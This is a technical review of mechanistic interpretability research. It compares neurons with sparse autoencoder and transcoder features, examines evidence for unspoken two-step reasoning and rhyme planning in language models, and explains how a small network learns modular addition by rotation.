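Readable labels turned out to be weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Paulo and Belrose had an automated system describe each feature, then tested whether the description could separate texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. One feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1 but had no real counterpart in the other run. Labels can also be inaccurate about when a feature activates. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview on Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God. A feature can also fail to activate in cases its label covers. One for words beginning with L may stay off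 for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature activates instead. Switching off the L feature to test its role would then miss part of what it was supposed to represent.

The reconstructed activations are also only approximate, so researchers tracing a computation have to include the unexplained remainder as an "error" term. Simpler tools often worked just as well for practical uses. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found no advantage over logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

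### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that part of the case against neurons came from comparisons that used the MLP's output, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. When they used the activations before that matrix instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They scored the remaining circuit by

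faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the logit difference and "none" means that every unit has its average value. If the full model gives 4, the circuit 3.8 and the fully averaged model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. With an improved method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score, and removing just those neurons destroyed almost all of the behaviour. Autoencoder features needed circuits of similar size.

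Arora and colleagues also traced prompts like the one about Dallas, which are a harder case than grammar. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small groups of neurons that handled separate steps, such as going from a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activity changed the answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then examined what transcoders learn. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely matched those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for much of the feature activity. In the later layers of the Gemma models they studied, the neuron features' share of this activity rose from 57.9 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 82.8 per cent at 27 billion. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

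Neuron features also reflected the model better than the other features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the original MLP responded to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Only about 22,000 of the 1 million features in one dictionary reappeared in a second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

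Transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output better than neurons did, and they were much better at very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself 75.6 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Keeping only the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but only after the researchers added a small correction. They had trained this correction partly on the same measure, which biases the comparison in favour of neurons.

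### The neuron studies of October and November 2026

Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Here g and u are dot products of the input with two learned directions. If g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3 and u = 2, it is about −0.3, because the gate is nearly closed. A feature that raises g therefore changes how much a feature that raises u affects the activation, so features interact within each gated neuron. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Researchers treat the two signs as separate units, called poles.

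Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, leaving 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. In the essay, Cammarata argues that researchers had mistaken an ordinary process, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization, for superposition. During training, a neuron branches out from the pattern it first detects to related ones. One neuron began with the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

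The two accounts lead to different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that the image model did not combine concepts arbitrarily, but language models may differ.

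Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to the rounder face of a dobermann. After a revision on 30 October, the essay acknowledges that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose.

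The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent also overstates the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the figures are not comparable. GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent, allows a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, though with different tools and a different criterion.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many separate MLPs, called experts:

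- For sparsity, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.
- For description, they grouped each neuron's strong activations by the job it was doing. Most neurons had a single job, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- For prediction, they gave a written description of a neuron to a judge model. It could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When it simulated strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

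These tests are more demanding than checking whether a label looks sensible, and the last one links the description to the neuron's effect. The 95 per cent is less impressive because random text is usually about something else, and texts that nearly fit the description would be harder to tell apart. The 2.9 per cent is an average over all tokens, so the harm could be more serious for the minority of tokens that require several steps of inference.

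In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons through their outputs. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

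### How context separates a neuron's meanings

A neuron that seems to mix unrelated topics, judging by the texts that activate it, can still have a single effect on the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

Other neurons do have several jobs, and the surrounding circuit determines which one applies. Tigges and colleagues separate a neuron's jobs, which they call modes, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) had already applied the same idea to images in *PURE*, where they examined a neuron that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes. Different lower-level units drove it in each case, so the researchers could split it into two "virtual" neurons, one active only with the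 dog circuit and the other only with the maze circuit.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined Gemma 3 4B as it translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 became active, each of which also responded to other things, and the layer had no neuron dedicated to "red". The transcoder built cleaner "red" features by combining two to four neurons. When one neuron was active together with the transcoder's "red" feature, its activations formed a cluster clearly separate from its unrelated uses.

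A neuron's meaning to the rest of the model can depend on which other neurons the context has activated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the three neurons adds 1 unit of "red" and 1 unit of a different second meaning to the residual stream, and all four meanings have perpendicular directions. Together the neurons add 3 units of "red" and 1 of each other meaning, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(red − 2) outputs 1. If only one of the three is active, because the text is about its second meaning, the stream contains 1 unit of "red". The later neuron then outputs 0, so the active neuron's contribution to "red" has no effect.

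### What remains in dispute

Researchers still disagree about how general the neuron results are. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons with readable routing roles but classes about 3,040 others as entangled, and suggests sparse autoencoders for those. Weak activations are another concern. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* recounts that Anthropic designed an MLP to have more readable neurons, but its researchers came to suspect that superposition had survived in the smaller activations. The Goodfire ablation suggests that weak activations matter little on average in Qwen, but they could still matter on particular prompts.

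Even if every unit had a clear meaning, the connections between units could still be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions overlap, so the weights can show a strong link between two unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such links went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A diagram based on weights alone would include interactions that never happen, and only data from actual contexts can rule them out. Nanda's objection in the Hindustan Times report is also about combinations, since a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and a description of either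 neuron alone would not reveal this.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

### Claims that survive a change of unit

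The number of interactions in a model depends on the dictionary used to describe it. If the dictionary has separate features for "Texas" and "capital", the toy neuron that fires only when both are present is an interaction between them. A larger dictionary might contain a single feature for "capital of Texas", and the neuron would then no longer count as an interaction. Both descriptions fit the same computation, so the number of features in a model, or of steps in a diagram of it, depends partly on the researcher's choices.

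A claim that the model works out "Texas" and uses it depends less on those choices. If replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activations changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the result holds whether the researcher found the state in neurons, in transcoder features or in J-lens directions, which are defined by the words they tend to make a model say. The edit still has to change only the state, because a badly chosen set of units could also encode the answer. Arora and colleagues got results with Llama's neurons similar to those Lindsey and colleagues had got with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This makes it unlikely that the intermediate step is an artefact of the dictionary, although the comparison was not controlled, because the models differed as well as the units.

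Claims that something is absent depend much more on the unit. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers check that a model will never lie. A third or more of the features found in one run appear in no other run, and some neurons are still unexplained, so failing to find a feature for deception would not show that the model lacks one.

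## Tracing unspoken steps and planned rhymes, 2024 to 2025

The Dallas prompt is a two-step question whose intermediate answer, "Texas", is never stated. In 2024, two groups used thousands of questions to look for such intermediate steps inside open models. In 2025, Anthropic used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed individual prompts. In one example, a couplet, the model seemed to choose its rhyme before writing the line.

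### Searching for the middle step

For *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues wrote 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". This prompt involves two steps, identifying the singer (Stevie Wonder) and then his mother (Lula). The researchers tested each step separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

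To test the first step, the researchers applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then swapped in a phrase that does not refer to Wonder, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, the original phrase should give the higher log probability. When the song changed, the original phrase did so at the best layer for 71 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When the relation changed, the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

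For the second step, they asked whether a push towards "Stevie Wonder" makes the model's predictions more like those it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Write x for the vector, E(x) for the log probability of the intermediate concept, and C(x) for the similarity between the two sets of predictions. The researchers moved x a small distance α in the direction that raises E fastest and checked whether C rose too. By the chain rule, the slope of C at α = 0 is a dot product of two gradients:

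dC/dα = ∇C · ∇E

The slope at the best layer was positive for 64 per cent of prompts in the 7B model, 65 per cent in the 13B model and 61 per cent in the 70B model. Larger models were therefore better at the first step but no better at the second.

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt in 46 per cent of cases when the song changed and 38 per cent when the relation changed, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The joint results add little to the separate ones, because the separate rates of 0.71 and 0.64 multiply to 0.45, so 46 per cent is about what two unrelated tests would give.

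Results also varied widely between types of question. For 12 of the 52 types, both tests succeeded on more than 64 per cent of prompts in the 70B model. However, the second test is lenient because it counts any positive slope, and neither test excludes memorised answers. The results suggest that a two-step route exists in these models, but do not show how often it determines the answer.

### A second step that starts too late

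In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut before looking inside the model. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate concept is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They also ran "The spouse of the performer is", which a model might complete with any famous name, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which it might complete by associating the song with Ono. They dropped every question that the model still answered correctly with a part missing, which removed between 10 and 14 per cent of 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The filter cannot detect when a model has memorised the answer to the whole question as a single fact.

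To find the steps, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. Their second prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ended with a placeholder. When the copied vector replaced the placeholder, the model named and described whatever the vector represented. The researchers looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the question. The table gives results for questions that the models answered correctly, with the average layer at which each name first appeared:

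| Model | Layers | Intermediate concept found | First layer | Answer found | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

The order fits a model that identifies Lennon first, moves information to the end of the question, and then finds Ono. Blocking attention and decoding the last token gave signs of this transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions. However, in three of the four LLaMA models, the answer became decodable at the last token at an earlier average layer than the intermediate concept. Attention may sometimes move facts about Lennon, rather than his identity, to the last token.

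The sequence also suggests why models can fail a question even when they know both facts it requires. For example, if a model can look up spouses only in layers 5 to 15, but "Lennon" reaches the last token at layer 18, the layers that could supply "Ono" have already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded a vector at a later layer, reran the prompt, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between again. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, so luck may account for some of these successes. But the successful pairs formed a pattern that the explanation predicts, with moves from upper to lower layers working best at the last token.

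### Made-up facts and longer chains

Using invented facts rules out memorised answers more reliably than a filter does. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are strong evidence of two-step inference, because no training text could have contained the combined answer. The failures show that a model can learn two facts separately without being able to combine them. Fine-tuning may store new facts in layers where they can be used for only one of the two steps, although the experiment did not establish this.

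Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied a similar problem in models trained from the start on a synthetic corpus. Their test questions had intermediate concepts that appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them, and a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly so that the second step can use early layers again, did no better. Zhang and Chen designed looped models that pass the intermediate concept to the second loop as a token embedding. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when the training loss covered only the answer. When the loss covered every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy rose and then fell. The model could still recall both facts but failed at the second step.

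Putting the facts in the prompt removes the problem of where the model stores them, but small pretrained models still struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year. The input was seven sentences about three people, so guessing would score 33.3 per cent. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. The test covered general pretraining at a modest size, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

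Longer chains also complicate the idea that each step has its own group of layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer first became decodable at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, while the first intermediate concept became decodable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.61. They did not find this reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them.

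The order in which a decoder finds an intermediate concept and the answer across a model's layers does not show which depends on the other. A model might recall "Austin" early as one of many candidates and still need "Texas" to select it. Decoding a concept also does not show that the model uses it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, summarises earlier work as finding that upper layers often fail to use an intermediate concept that the model has correctly retrieved.

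### How Anthropic built attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributes to others on a single prompt. Anthropic's March 2025 methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the technique on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers began with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which approximates all of Claude's MLP layers. They ran Claude on a prompt and replaced each MLP's neurons with the transcoder features active on that prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the MLP's, they added an error node, which makes up the difference but has no readable meaning. The transcoder does not approximate attention, so they copied the attention patterns from the original run and held them fixed.

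Fixing the patterns makes the remaining arithmetic simple. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that the direct effects between features are exact if the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation stay fixed. If feature s has strength aₛ, and wₛₜ is the total weight from s to a later feature t, then

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + bₜ

where bₜ is a constant. Each term aₛwₛₜ is an arrow, or edge, in the graph. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 2 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 0.5 directly from "Dallas", and bₜ is −3. Its input is 1.5, so it becomes active. Without the contribution from "Texas", or without the one from "say a capital", the input is −0.5 and the feature stays off. The edges add up, but the cut-off at zero makes the effect of "Texas" depend on "say a capital", much as in the toy neuron that needed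 both "Texas" and "capital".

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers deleted nodes and edges that contributed little to the output. They then sorted the remaining features by hand into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The resulting diagram has a few boxes and arrows, and it reflects their judgement about which features belong together. It also cannot show why the model attended to particular tokens, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

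The resulting graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same output as Claude in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. They first labeled and grouped the features, then turned groups down or up and measured the effect on other features and on Claude's output.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The "capital" features activate features for saying a capital, and these combine with the "Texas" features to activate "say Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

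Changes to Claude's activations had the effects that the graph predicted. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Claude named the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" itself made Claude continue with something other than a capital.

For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

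There is clear evidence here that Claude passes three of the five tests of internal reasoning. Claude represents "Texas", and replacing that representation produces the answer that two-step inference predicts. The state features must also come before at least part of the answer's computation, because otherwise changing them could not have changed the answer.

The evidence partly supports the claim that one mechanism serves different prompts. The California features came from a prompt about Oakland and still worked after "Dallas", so the step from state to capital is not specific to one city. But the prompts in these swaps all asked for a capital, so the results don't show whether the same "Texas" features would help name the state's governor. Another example in the paper gives broader evidence of reuse. The researchers gave Claude a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French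 and Chinese. When they activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. They had to activate these features at six times their original strength, so this result is also better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

The example does not pass the remaining test, which is to exclude shortcuts. The graph contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A strong swap shows that the two-step route can override the shortcut, but it does not measure how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes. A prompt stating that Dallas is in Ohio would put the two routes in competition, but the swap experiment did not include one.

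### Where the graphs may mislead

The Dallas example was selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Researchers cannot tell from the graphs how often Claude answers two-step questions this way, because a prompt with a messy computation is less likely to yield a graph they can read.

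Some of the checks on a graph are also weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held the activations at their new values up to a chosen layer and let Claude run normally after it. Up to that layer, the changes agree with the graph's direct effects by construction. The graph can also contain multi-step chains that do not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in Claude's output, such as the change to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

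A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent how many steps a model takes. Because its features write to several layers, it can sometimes reproduce the result of a chain of steps without reproducing the chain. Researchers on an online forum demonstrated this in a small logical network whose true circuit they knew. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The researchers also found early signs that, in real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

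This error would hide intermediate steps, so it is a poor explanation for a graph in which "Texas" does appear. But it does cast doubt on the shortcut edge from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", which could be a real association in Claude or part of the two-step route that the transcoder has compressed.

Other researchers have since been able to check the method on models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds the graphs and runs the interventions. Hanna and Ameisen report that the circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to Claude's, although Claude is far more capable. Arora and colleagues found consistent results using neuron circuits, which need no transcoder. In 2026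 researchers also used the J-lens to swap intermediate concepts.

Methods that avoid a replacement model are at an earlier stage. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace an output back through the original model's attention and MLP layers without training a second network. Unlike an attribution graph with fixed attention, their method assigns credit to the queries and keys that determined where a head attended. In GPT-2 small, it gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 per cent of prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Finding a name in the prompt is much easier than supplying a fact the prompt does not state.

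### The rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" ran back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These later fed features for saying "rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

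The location of the effect is the most striking evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", found in another poem, at one position at a time. This changed the final word only at the line break. If the "green" feature only made "green" more likely as the next token, the intervention should have worked best just before the last word.

The candidate rhyme word also affected the words leading up to it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains neither the animal nor the comparison. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle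 light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't rhyme.

For the last word of the line, "rabbit" at the line break is an answer the model prepared early. It is an intermediate concept only for the earlier words, such as "like", which the model chooses based on a word that is not yet in the text. For that choice, the example does well on four of the five tests: Claude represents the word "rabbit", suppressing that representation changes the line in a fitting way, the representation is active before the line begins, and features from one poem work in others. The example also looks like pre-caching, since the features have most of their effect several tokens later.

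Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because "hunger" and "carrot" already suggest a rabbit, and some of the line's wording could follow from that topic without any plan. The "green" injections help to rule them out, since Claude described the shelves as "vibrant and green" even though nothing about boxes of books suggests green. But these injections show only that Claude can write towards a word that researchers impose, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the features or Claude did not plan.

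### Rhyme planning in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected in *What's the plan?* that the evidence for rhyme planning in Claude rested on a few persuasive examples, which outsiders could not reproduce because Claude's weights are not public. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token at the end of the first line.

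The steered models usually ended the next line with the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also took second lines that models had written without steering, removed the final word and the whole first line, and had the model complete them. In every model, the completion matched the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, from 1 billion parameters upwards.

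The change of rhyme alone does not support this conclusion. Steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, where altering the vector is similar to altering the word itself. A model that attends to that word only when choosing the final word of the second line would also produce the new rhyme, without any planning. The completion test is better evidence, but the two lines of a couplet usually share a topic, which could make some final words more likely even without planning.

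Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write both the later word and the words that prepare for it. They first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time.

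Features for "accountant" were active before the 14B model wrote the article "an", and switching them off made "an" less likely. Where models had failed, raising such features to five times their strength greatly improved their choice of "an". The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features worked partly by activating features for the article. This is a small but fairly clean example of a word the model has not yet written determining the word before it.

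In couplets, by contrast, the graphs for larger Qwen models showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the last word of the first line, and the model retrieved the rhyme from there. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of 60 per cent.

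They then tested whether the steered model had prepared for its new rhyme. They removed the last word from its steered line and from its original line, and had the model finish both lines while they were still steering it. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each case, so the steered wording had not made that rhyme more likely. The larger models sometimes prepared short phrases, such as "in the night", but planning several words ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters.

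The most direct attempt to find Claude's planning site in open models failed. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Of 444 combinations of poem and injected rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effective position was the last token before the rhyme. The line break had no effect on the rhyme in any model.

Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the line break, steered the models there, and let them write the whole line. Across 8,640 lines, the injection had a strong effect on the next word and none beyond it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and keeps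 the poem's own rhyme.

Jacopin also ran a last experiment without transcoders, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word before the line break. At every layer, he replaced the vector at one poem's line break with the vector from the other's. Gemma switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two vectors differed, so the line break carried some information about the preceding word, but Gemma did not use it to select the rhyme. This fits the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen. The original rhyme word was still in the text, and a model that attends to that word would be unaffected by a change at the line break.

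Jacopin's models are much smaller than Claude and their transcoders have far fewer features, so the results do not refute the finding in Claude. They show how sensitive such experiments are to the researcher's choices. In the smallest Qwen model, swapping one injected feature for another raised the measured effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though the resulting probability was still only 0.009. Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical steering strength for the Claude experiment, so nobody can match it exactly.

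In the open models, the evidence for long-range rhyme planning is weak, but short-range preparation increases with model size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn and that teacher-forcing may reduce the pressure to learn it, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model has predicted "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which may make planning more useful.

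## Arithmetic as a general method or a set of heuristics, 2023 to 2025

Unlike finding a rhyme, adding two numbers has a standard procedure that works for numbers of any length. Researchers can therefore compare what a model does with that procedure. The model might have memorised the answer to each sum, it might use heuristics (rules of thumb that each cover some range of cases), or it might have a procedure that covers every case. The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a tiny network that only did addition.

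### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, so it had mostly memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed improvement "grokking".

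By then the network was adding numbers by rotating them around circles. It gives each number a an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how fast the angle grows. The embedding contains the cosine and sine of each angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine them according to two identities:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

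Each term multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b, so the calculation depends on these features interacting. The output matrices then give each candidate answer c a score of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is at 175.2 degrees, with cosine −0.997 and sine 0.083. The number 71 is at 226.2 degrees, with cosine −0.692 and sine −0.722. The first identity gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.75, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

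A single circle is not precise enough, because the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's output lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved performance slightly. This is strong evidence of a general procedure, though only in the sense that it works for every pair of numbers below 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a circuit captures the principle behind the examples instead of storing them one by one.

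Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit formed gradually while the same network still contained memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came later, when weight decay, a part of training that pushes weights towards zero, removed those answers.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task just by changing the training settings. A general method can also be hard to recognise. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that one network trained on modular multiplication turned multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies because researchers were using a Fourier transform suited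 to addition.

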